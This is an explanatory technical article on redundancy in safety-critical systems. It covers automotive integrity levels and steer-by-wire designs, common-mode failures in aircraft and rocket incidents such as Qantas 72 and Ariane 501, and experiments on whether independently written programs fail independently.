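In *Electronic Throttle Control*, Mauser and Thurner (1999) calculated how much such checks help by comparing four designs. They worked at Siemens, which made these controllers. They divided the system into 40 blocks with 72 ways to fail. The main danger was a runaway, in which the engine produces far more power than the driver wants. They judged only two of the designs safe enough to build. Both had two processors that tested each other, and both did the safety-critical calculations twice. In the better one, each processor also had its own converter for the pedal signals, and no single fault inside the controller could cause a runaway.

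Wrong torque requests from other parts of the car, such as the automatic gearbox, could still cause a runaway. These requests arrived over the car's network, and the controller could not recognise them as wrong. They were the largest cause of runaways from single faults, and Mauser and Thurner concluded that signals meant for comfort functions had become safety-critical. They published their results in arbitrary units, so readers can rank the designs but can't tell how safe any of them was.

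### Integrity levels A to D

The protection a function needs depends on how much harm its failure could cause. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, expresses this as an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard it is for people to avoid that harm (1 to 3). The standard sets the level with a table, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

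For an engine controller, *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) rates unintended acceleration as a hazard at ASIL B and missing acceleration as only QM. A design that can respond to a fault only by stopping the engine is therefore good enough, since a needless shutdown is just a nuisance.

The standard also sets targets for random hardware faults. The first column of percentages gives the minimum share of the hardware's failure rate that must come from faults that are harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. The second column covers faults that do no harm alone but could go undetected until another fault occurs.

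| Level | Protection against single faults | Protection against hidden faults | Rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% | Below 100 per billion hours |
| C | 97% | 80% | Below 100 per billion hours |
| D | 99% | 90% | Below 10 per billion hours |

ASIL A has no such targets, and those for B are recommendations. Even the limit for D, 10 failures per billion hours, is ten times looser than the figure for catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is one per billion hours. At the D limit, a million cars each driven 400 hours a year would have about four such failures a year. But a failure in a car endangers far fewer people than the loss of an airliner, and many drivers would avoid a crash.

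### Splitting a requirement in two

Developing a complicated program to ASIL D is expensive, so the standard lets engineers split a requirement between two elements if each can meet it without the other. They can split D into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Becker and colleagues note that the engineers must demonstrate that the elements are independent.

In an ordinary power steering system with a steering column, the requirement that the system must not steer by itself is rated ASIL D. The main controller calculates how hard the motor should help the driver. A separate monitor calculates a reasonable range of torque and cuts the motor's power if the command falls outside it. If engineers split the requirement into B and B, they develop both elements to level B instead of one to level D. The split relaxes the development process but not the hardware targets, so the two elements together must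 still meet the limit of 10 dangerous failures per billion hours.

Suppose the main controller sends a dangerous command 500 times per billion hours and the monitor catches 99% of these. Five per billion hours get through, half the limit. Regular tests reveal a broken monitor before long, as they do for the monitoring lanes on Airbus aircraft.

Suppose that 2% of the main controller's dangerous failures have a cause that also disables the monitor. These add 10 failures per billion hours, for a total of about 15, and the system misses its target. To meet the target, the engineers would have to keep the shared fraction below about 1%.

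Engineers look for such causes in a dependent-failure analysis, which ISO 26262 requires before they can rely on a split. It covers common-cause failures and also cascading failures, in which a fault in one element spreads to another. In this example, they would ask:

- Do the controller and monitor share a power supply or a clock? The monitor may need its own voltage regulator and oscillator.
- Do they read the same sensor through the same converter? A wrong reference voltage would then mislead both.
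- Does their software share a library, or did the same team write both programs from the same specification?
- Could heat or water in the housing reach both chips?
- Could a fault in the controller overload the monitor or overwrite its memory?

The analysis relies mostly on engineering judgement, because nobody can measure a figure such as 2% before the cars are on the road. For example, it should catch a flaw in some of the designs in Mauser and Thurner's throttle study, which had two pedal sensors but passed both signals through one converter. A faulty reference voltage could therefore make both readings wrong.

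### Steering without a mechanical link

In a steer-by-wire car, sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel, and motors turn the road wheels. Another motor at the steering wheel lets the driver feel the road. If no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, the driver cannot steer when the controller shuts down.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026), the first international standard for these systems, rates both self-steering and the loss of steering at ASIL D. It requires that the driver still be able to control the car's direction after an electrical fault, including one in the power supply or the car's network. Preventing self-steering conflicts with preserving steering, because a controller that shuts down at the first sign of trouble is good at preventing self-steering but risks a loss of steering with every false alarm.

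According to Becker and colleagues, two controllers are enough for steering if the car keeps a mechanical backup, because any disagreement between them can trigger the backup. Without a backup, the steering has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault. For that case, they describe using either three controllers that vote or two pairs of controllers in which each pair checks itself.

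| | Two self-checking pairs | Three voting units |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Four | Three |
| First fault | The affected pair stops and the other steers | The other two outvote the faulty unit |
| Second fault | Harmless in the stopped pair, otherwise no pair is left | The last two disagree and cannot tell which is right |
| Chance of losing control, if each processor fails with probability q | About 4q² | About 3q² |
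| Wrong command that goes undetected | Both processors in the active pair make the same error | Two of the three make the same error |

The difference between 4q² and 3q² is too small to matter, and with reliable processors even a small share of common-cause failures would outweigh either figure.

The choice therefore depends more on what is easy to build. A lockstep chip already contains a self-checking pair, so two ordinary chips can replace four separate processors, and each can drive its own steering motor. Three voting units need matching inputs, close timing, and either a voter that is not a single point of failure or three motors that push against each other. Two self-checking pairs avoid most of these requirements but need reliable logic to decide which pair steers. The changeover must be quick, because a car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second. Becker and colleagues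 say the changeover must also not cause driver errors.

It makes more sense to triplicate sensors than computers, because sensors cost less. Efficient Design, an engineering website, describes a steer-by-wire system with two processors, two power supplies, two communication links and two motors on the steering rack. The system has three angle sensors at each end, which is enough for mid-value selection.

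Cars need less redundancy than airliners because they can slow down. The ISO standard treats a car as safe once its speed is 10 km/h or less and the driver has received a warning. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes a car from 130 km/h to 10 km/h in about 17 seconds. Becker and colleagues suggest a scheme for triple-redundant systems in which a first fault turns on an amber light and leaves full steering, and a second fault restricts engine power. If all the redundant elements fail, the car slows to a stop and may use its brakes to steer a little.

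Braking by wire raises a similar problem, but most such systems keep a hydraulic path that lets the driver push brake fluid to the wheels by pressing harder on the pedal. Fully electric brakes have no fluid, so they lack this backup. They have a brake at each wheel, which suits self-checking pairs. If each pair controls two wheels, a fault in one pair disables only half of the brakes. The failed brakes should normally release, because a brake stuck on at one wheel can pull the car sideways.

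### The Infiniti Q50's three ECUs

The Infiniti Q50, which went on sale in 2013, had steer-by-wire with three steering ECUs. Nissan's documents do not describe any voting among them.

When Nissan (2012) announced its steering technology, it said that if one ECU malfunctioned, another would instantly take control. In extreme cases, such as a loss of power, a clutch would connect the steering wheel to the road wheels mechanically. A later Infiniti press release confirms the three separate ECUs and the mechanical link. However, an Infiniti engineer told Vehicle Dynamics International that if any one of the three ECUs detected a problem, the car would go straight to mechanical steering. Neither account describes a majority vote, and they conflict on what happened after a first fault. Nissan may have changed the design before production, or one of the accounts may be simplified.

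Repair instructions from Infiniti (2013) also suggest that the three ECUs did not vote. They list the ECUs under different names and part numbers, and one of them also serves as the ECU for electric power steering. The car had three motors, one at the steering wheel and two on the rack, and each ECU controlled one motor while monitoring the others. The three ECUs most likely did different jobs and checked each other, like the levels of E-Gas, rather than all calculating the same command.

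Infiniti issued those instructions for a recall of about 23 cars that had received a faulty software update. In temperatures below freezing, the error could affect the steering and make the car harder to control. Technicians had to reprogram all three units. A larger recall followed in 2016 for another software problem. According to Nissan's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 16V-430* (2016), the software could miscalculate the steering ratio if the driver started the car with the wheels turned and the battery voltage very low. The steering wheel would then sit off-centre and the car would respond differently. The recall covered 28,182 cars, though Nissan knew of only two incidents that might have had this cause.

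The clutch did let drivers keep steering when a false alarm shut off the electronic steering. In a separate service campaign for 2,169 cars, Infiniti warned that at about −25°C the software could switch to manual steering when the car started, which made the wheel harder to turn. In a car without a steering column, the only backup after such a needless shutdown would be another electronic channel.

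### The 2026 Mercedes EQS and its rules

Mercedes-Benz now sells its EQS electric saloon with an optional steer-by-wire system that has no mechanical fallback. Vehicle Dynamics International's *Mercedes-Benz introduces steer-by-wire on updated EQS* (2026) reports that two independent signal paths connect the steering wheel to the front wheels. If necessary, the car can also change direction by steering its rear wheels or braking individual wheels. Consumer Reports adds that the EQS has redundant sets of motors and sensors, and names the Tesla Cybertruck as another vehicle that steers by wire.

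With only two paths, the car cannot use a majority vote to tell which one is working correctly, and public descriptions of the EQS don't explain which method Mercedes-Benz chose instead. The company reports more than a million kilometres of testing on benches, test tracks and roads. At an average of 50 km/h, a million kilometres takes 20,000 hours, far too little to demonstrate a rate of 10 failures per billion hours.

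In Europe and many other markets, a car must meet UN Regulation No. 79 on steering equipment before it can be sold. The ISO standard, published on 29 May 2026, about six weeks after reports of the new EQS, cites this regulation for the 10 km/h threshold. The standard sets minimum requirements, and manufacturers still have to apply ISO 26262 in full. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards and must recall any with a safety defect, as Nissan did with the Q50.

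The ISO standard applies only while a driver holds the steering wheel, so it sets no requirements for automated steering. According to its introduction, nobody yet has experience with widespread use of steer-by-wire in mass-produced cars. The record of conventional steering therefore gives little guidance on how often steer-by-wire systems will fail.

### Three cores that vote

A lockstep chip with a third core could carry on after a fault instead of resetting. Arm, the British company whose processor designs are common in car electronics, developed one called Triple Core Lock-Step. Its three Cortex-R5 cores run the same instructions, and a voter passes on the majority output. When one core's output differs, the voter masks the error. To get back into step, the cores then save their state to memory through the voter, restart, and load the same corrected state. Koenig and Holt's triplicated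 computers of 1979 recovered in a broadly similar way.

Arm's researchers named cars as a possible use, but they built their prototype for a telecommunications satellite's computer, where radiation makes upsets much more common. The processor does not appear to have reached production cars. A car can often tolerate the short interruption of a reset. A third core on the same chip would not help if the chip lost power, so a steering system that must survive the loss of a chip needs a second chip anyway. The name of Infineon's TriCore car chips refers to a processor design that combines three kinds of function, not to three cores that vote.

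### Computers for automated driving

An automated car cannot rely on a driver to take over within a second, so its driving computer needs a fallback. Manufacturers have mostly duplicated the computer or added a backup rather than building three that vote.

In 2019, Tesla's engineers presented a driving computer with two identical chips on one board. Each chip had its own memory and power supply, and each worked out a plan for the car's next movements. Before the car acted, the chips compared their plans rather than taking a majority vote.

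Waymo's safety reports describe a backup computer in its driverless taxis that runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main computer has failed. The cars also have a second braking system, redundant steering motors with separate controllers, and independent power sources. The backup computer has a simpler task than the main one because it only has to stop the car safely, not complete the journey. But it helps only if it detects the failure, which is easy when the main computer stops responding but harder when that computer appears to be working normally while steering towards the wrong lane.

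Exact voting would be difficult for driving computers because two healthy ones can choose different but equally safe paths. If one plans to pass a parked van on the left and another plans to wait behind it, a voter should not average the two plans.

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) proposes monitors that check each other. Several powerful chips run the driving software, and a monitoring layer on one of them sends the others challenges that they must answer correctly, much as the third level of E-Gas does. A separate safety controller checks that monitoring layer, along with the actuators and the power and data networks, and can switch off the layer's power. If the safety controller fails, the monitoring layer takes over. The monitors can also compare the main channel with an independent safety channel, or combine data from different kinds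 of sensors.

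## When have redundant flight systems failed together?

A voter masks a fault only if most of its inputs are right and its own rules work as intended. Investigators have documented flights on which one of these conditions was not met, even though the aircraft or rocket carried the spare equipment its designers thought necessary.

Three of these cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Airbus airliners measure the angle with three vanes on the fuselage that swing with the airflow. If the angle gets too close to the one at which the wing stalls, the flight computers push the nose down.

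### Two frozen sensors against one good one

On 27 November 2008, flight 888T took off from Perpignan, France, to check the systems of a leased A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the vanes of the angle-of-attack sensors. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reprints the finding of the French accident investigators, the BEA, that water had entered sensors 1 and 2. The water froze at 32,000 feet and held their vanes at 4.2° and 3.8°, while sensor 3 kept working.

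About 40 minutes later, at 3,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to check that the stall protection would act. When the stall warning sounded, the nose was 18.6° above the horizon and the aircraft was flying almost level, so the true angle of attack was about 20°. Without the corrections that the computers apply to each vane, the three readings were roughly 4.2°, 3.8° and 20°. Choosing the middle value gives 4.2°, which is wrong. Rejecting the reading furthest from the average, 9.3°, would discard the correct one.

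The protection never acted, but sensor 3 did set off the stall warning. The captain responded with full power and then pushed the stick forward. But the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up while the aircraft was slowing, and nobody moved it back. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute later, killing all seven people on board, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*.

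The frozen sensors were not the only cause. The crew had no training for this kind of flight and improvised the check at low altitude, although Airbus's manual for such flights specifies 14,000 feet. They also missed a clue to the fault, a cockpit display message to check the aircraft's weight. The message appeared because the aircraft's two estimates of its weight disagreed. One estimate is calculated from the angle of attack, and the other from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Comparing them could reveal the fault because only the first depended on the vanes.

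Lufthansa flight 1829 had the same fault on 5 November 2014, but with the opposite effect. The aircraft, an A321 carrying 109 people, had taken off from Bilbao in the rain. Two sensors froze during the climb, at 4.2° and 4.6°, according to the interim report by the German investigators, BFU (2015). The angle that triggers the stall protection falls as the aircraft goes faster, and it eventually reached 4.2°. The computers were using a frozen angle of 4.5°, so when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, they pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not stalling.

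The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot had pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back. The captain took over, pulled it all the way back and levelled off at 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet. The captain then had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

The A321's elevator and aileron computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that strays too far. If the true angle was 2.0°, for example, the readings of 4.2°, 4.6° and 2.0° average 3.6°. The two frozen sensors differ from that by 0.6° and 1.0°, and the good one, sensor 3, by 1.6°. The computers rejected sensor 3 a minute after the nose had started to drop. This made little difference, because they calculate with sensors 1 and 2 alone unless one of those has been rejected, and use sensor 3 only to help decide whether to reject one.

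The result also misled technicians on the ground. A maintenance message identified sensor 3 as faulty, so they suggested switching off the unit that processed its data, if necessary. The crew tried this, and nothing changed. About 15 minutes later, after looking at the sensor readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit, which disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

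The BFU examined the sensors with their manufacturer and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. The evidence for how water or ice got in is therefore much weaker than in the Perpignan accident.

Airbus had foreseen this kind of failure on the larger A330 and A340. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the company knew that two sensors with similar errors would cause the computers to reject the third, correct one. It considered a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable", which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours.

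That judgement is reasonable if the failures are independent. If each sensor sticks once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two of the three stick in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. But one wash or rain shower can wet several sensors, which then freeze in the same cold air. They freeze at similar angles because in steady flight they are measuring nearly the same airflow, so the failed sensors agree with each other.

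In December 2014, Airbus told crews to disable the protection in such a case by switching off two of the three air data units. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day.

### One faulty unit on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values. These units supply the flight computers with data on airspeed, angle of attack and motion. The other two worked normally throughout, so a middle-value vote would have excluded the false values.

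Airbus did not use the middle value for the angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the one on the left. The designers were trying to avoid a shared error, and their alternative worked like this:

1. Compare the three readings 25 times a second. If one stays too far from the middle value for more than a second, reject it for the rest of the flight.
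2. Calculate with the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how quickly that average may change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 jumps away from the middle value, ignore both and keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the next average without limiting the change or comparing the sensors, then go back to step 2.

A single brief spike does no harm, and a lasting error gets its sensor rejected. The gap is in step 4. If a second spike is present exactly when the 1.2 seconds run out, the computers accept it. Airbus later reproduced the first of the aircraft's two sudden dives in a simulation with these values:

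| Time after first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s, first spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| First spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s, second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| 1.6 s, second spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

At 26°, two protective functions acted together, one moving the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

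The first computer's monitoring lane detected a disagreement with its command lane, but only because the two had sampled the false data at slightly different times. Control passed to other computers, but they used the same rules and received the same data, so they could not prevent a second pitch-down less than three minutes later. Separate teams had written the software for the two lanes, but they worked from the same specification, so both lanes had the same gap.

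The design was based on the assumption that a faulty unit would produce either an isolated spike or a lasting error. Reviews, safety analysis and simulations in 1991 and 1992 did not cover repeated spikes in enough detail to reveal the problem. Airbus has since redesigned the rules.

### A discarded sensor returns on Malaysia Airlines 124

Australian investigators had already examined a different failure on a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. The 777's main unit for measuring motion contained six accelerometers, more than it needed, so it could exclude a faulty one and keep working. One had failed in June 2001, and the unit excluded it and stayed in service for another four years.

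During the climb, another accelerometer failed. The unit should have excluded both, but a software error let it resume using readings from the one that had failed in 2001. It then sent false acceleration data to the flight computers and the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up and climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

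The aircraft still had enough working accelerometers to measure its motion, but the design wrongly assumed that a sensor, once excluded, would stay excluded. The error could remain hidden for years because it had no effect until a second accelerometer failed, and that part of the program rarely runs in flight.

### Ariane 5 loses both its guidance units

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems to measure its position and movement, one active and the other running as a backup. The two systems had identical hardware and software, and much of the software was taken from the Ariane 4.

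A board of inquiry chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss of the Ariane 5 to one conversion between number formats. The program stored a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had always fitted on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times faster, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The designers had left this conversion unprotected against such an error, although they had protected some of the program's others.

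An error of this kind made the unit shut down so that the backup could take over. But the backup, running the same program on the same input, had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main flight computer, which treated it as real flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

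The board blamed a habit in the Ariane programme of preparing only for random hardware faults. Shutting down the unit was the wrong response to this design fault, because even a rough estimate of the rocket's position would have been better than none. The failed calculation helped to align the unit before launch and was not needed in flight. The software kept it running early in the flight only because the Ariane 4 had once required this.

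### Three healthy computers disconnect at Taipei

All three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed as it touched down at Taipei's Songshan airport on 14 June 2020. The failure disabled the thrust reversers, the automatic brakes and the spoilers that press the aircraft onto the runway. The pilots braked manually and stopped about ten metres before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

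Taiwan's Transportation Safety Board found no broken part that explained the loss. On touchdown, each computer switches from its rules for steering in flight to those for steering on the ground. The first computer's command and monitoring lanes switched at slightly different moments while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals. As a result, the rudder commands they calculated differed by more than the permitted amount, and the computer disconnected itself. The second and third computers each took over in the same conditions and disconnected for the same reason.

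Daniels classed this as a Byzantine fault, but the investigators attributed it simply to the lanes of each computer being too far out of sync. The lanes run on separate clocks by design. The ATSB's report on Qantas 72 lists this among the A330's safety features because it gives the two lanes slightly different samples of the same data.

A self-checking pair is designed on the assumption that if its halves disagree, one of them is faulty. At Taipei the halves disagreed though neither was faulty, and this happened in all three computers, one after another, because they had the same design. The aircraft's secondary computers, which are of a different type, kept working, so the pilots still had control of the rudder and elevators.

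### JetBlue 1230

The best-known recent case, and the least settled, is JetBlue flight 1230. On 30 October 2025, the A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by NTSB Reports, an independent website.

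JetBlue told the US regulator that the second of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) had registered a pitch fault and been replaced, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The French investigators, the BEA, wrote in an early notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, that the movement "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". If so, the standby computer took over too late to prevent the injuries.

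Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that strong solar radiation could damage data that the flight controls need. According to *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, Airbus engineers reached this conclusion by testing possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruling out everything except a single event upset. The affected ELACs ran a recent software version, L104.

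Solar radiation was probably not responsible, because it causes upsets mainly during bursts of high-energy protons and none was in progress on 30 October. SIDC therefore considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause. The remedy is much the same in either case, because the computer has to tolerate a flipped bit regardless of its source.

The European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive on the day of Airbus's announcement, and the US FAA (2026) issued a matching one. Airlines had to install the previous software version, L103+, on each affected aircraft before its next flight, except that the aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work. The order affected about 6,000 aircraft. The change took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, but some older ones needed new hardware, according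 to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and defines more precisely which computers it covers. Airlines may now install approved versions besides L103+ and must amend their flight manuals. The worst case EASA wants to prevent is an elevator movement strong enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

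The official statements differ in how firmly they connect the software to the incident. The directive calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor". EASA's announcement of the directive goes further, saying that a software update introduced a susceptibility that "manifested itself" on the JetBlue flight. The NTSB says only that Airbus identified a concern with the software's design as a possible factor. It describes its investigation as ongoing and has not published a final report or a probable cause.

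Nobody outside the investigation knows why the computer's command and monitoring lanes failed to stop the wrong command sooner. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without a cross-check. That would fit the known facts, since an upset in one lane should normally make its output differ from the other's. Daniels also suspects that the program did not keep spare copies of critical values, but points out that Airbus has released too little information to do more than guess.

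### How common are upsets in flight computers?

Particle strikes in flight are routine. On 11 November 2025, less than two weeks after the JetBlue incident, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its usual level. SIDC reports that scientists estimated aircraft memory could have had about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak.

If the usual error rate is a tenth of that, a flight computer with one megabyte of memory would have an upset about once every 170 hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day with one such computer, would have nearly 300 upsets a day. The real number depends on the type of memory and could be very different, but even a hundredth of this estimate would be about a thousand upsets a year. Almost all pass unnoticed because error-correcting memory repairs them, the program overwrites the wrong value, or another channel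 exposes it.

The industry guidance that Daniels summarises recommends that programmers also add protection by repeating calculations, regularly rewriting the settings of input and output circuits, and avoiding tests for exact equality. For example, suppose a program counts up and stops when the count equals 100. If an upset changes 99 to 227, the program skips 100 and keeps counting. If the program instead stops at any value of 100 or more, the upset only makes it stop one step early.

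Investigators can rarely prove that a particle caused a particular failure, because a flipped bit leaves no physical trace and disappears when the computer restarts. The faulty unit on Qantas 72 worked normally after a restart. The ATSB established that the unit had been attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another, but did not find the trigger. It judged a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and did not have enough evidence to decide how likely a particle strike was. SIDC's statement that the ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely is therefore wrong.

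### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

When a voter masks a fault, the flight continues and usually nobody writes a report, so accident reports are a very unrepresentative sample of faults. In the earlier example, three channels each fail once in a thousand flights, and 1% of those failures come from a shared cause. In a million flights, one channel fails alone on about 2,970, and the vote masks the fault. The whole system fails on about 13 flights, 10 of them from a shared cause. Voting therefore masks more than 99% of the faults, but someone who read only the 13 accident reports would see mostly shared causes and might conclude that voting is nearly useless.

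Incident reports can also make failures look rarer than they are. On flight 888T, two frozen sensors had no noticeable effect for 40 minutes, until the crew slowed the aircraft for a check. If the crew had skipped that check, as the captain had considered doing, the aircraft might well have landed safely with the fault undiscovered. Recorded data from ordinary flights can reveal such faults, because a frozen sensor's readings stay unusually constant. During the Lufthansa investigation, the BFU received such analyses that airlines had collected. The analyses used different methods, and at the time of its interim report the BFU had not yet determined how likely a similar incident was.

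Even when the number of flying hours is known, one event is not enough to estimate a failure rate precisely. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, the Qantas accident was the only known case in which this gap in the rules made an aircraft pitch down. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic. Certification allowed hazardous failures up to once in 10 million hours, so the ATSB concluded that the design had stayed within the acceptable range. But a single event in 28 million hours is statistically compatible with a true rate between about once in 5 million hours and once in a billion. Some of that range is above the limit, so the record is consistent with the requirement but can't confirm that the design met it.

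An average failure rate can also hide large differences between units. The fault that produced the false data occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, or once in about 43 million hours. Two of the three cases, in 2006 and 2008, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. The ATSB thought it likely that only a few units were susceptible. The average greatly understated the failure rate for those units and probably overstated it for the rest.

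These cases are much better evidence of how redundant systems fail together than of how often they do. One well-documented accident is enough to prove that two sensors can freeze at matching angles, or that three healthy computers can disconnect one after another. To find out how often such things happen, engineers would also have to count the faults that do no harm. Some aircraft already record some of these faults. The A380 landing gear software that Daniels helped write logs to permanent memory every corrupted value it repairs, but Daniels does not know the totals.

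## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Programmers who work separately still tend to make mistakes in the same places, so their programs fail together more often than they would if the failures were independent. Researchers can measure how much more often in an experiment, by running many programs on the same inputs and counting every failure. They cannot measure this from accident reports.

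Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority result. If the programs fail independently, the formula for three voting channels also applies to design faults.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 yes-or-no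 results.

Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases. They had also rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, which made it less likely that unclear wording would cause shared mistakes.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per program. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, based on the published test statistic. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two of the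 inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail.

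Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and three former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was not a fair test of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

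Critics objected that students had written the programs casually, as a class project, and that 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 cases came on top of the students' own testing. The students' programs also had a lower average failure rate, 0.07%, than the programs in any of the critics' own experiments with an available rate.

The critics also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical. But this result counts identical faults, while a voter compares outputs, and Knight and Leveson had found that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. The critics also took the length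 of the UCLA specification, 64 pages compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, as a sign of a more serious experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that the extra pages specified which algorithms to use, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Critics also argued that coincident failures matter only if the wrong answers match, since otherwise the voter finds no majority and detects the fault. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed. That is true of a flight control system, which has to keep working. For a system that can stop safely, the objection is reasonable, because three different wrong answers are much less dangerous than two that agree.

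The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, whose results also contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. The experiment used methods similar to those at UCLA, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics worked on it. Better development methods might still reduce coincident failures, but no controlled comparison had shown this when Knight and Leveson wrote their reply.

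### Why working separately is not enough

Programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing but the task. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by supposing that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

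P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that one program in ten fails on each input in the remaining 1%. The average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, or 1,000 in a million. Two programs both fail on 100 inputs in a million on average, because 1% of inputs are hard and the chance that both fail on a hard input is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on only one input in a million.

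*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why separately written programs do not fail independently. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In the beta-factor model, by contrast, a separate event disables all the channels at once.

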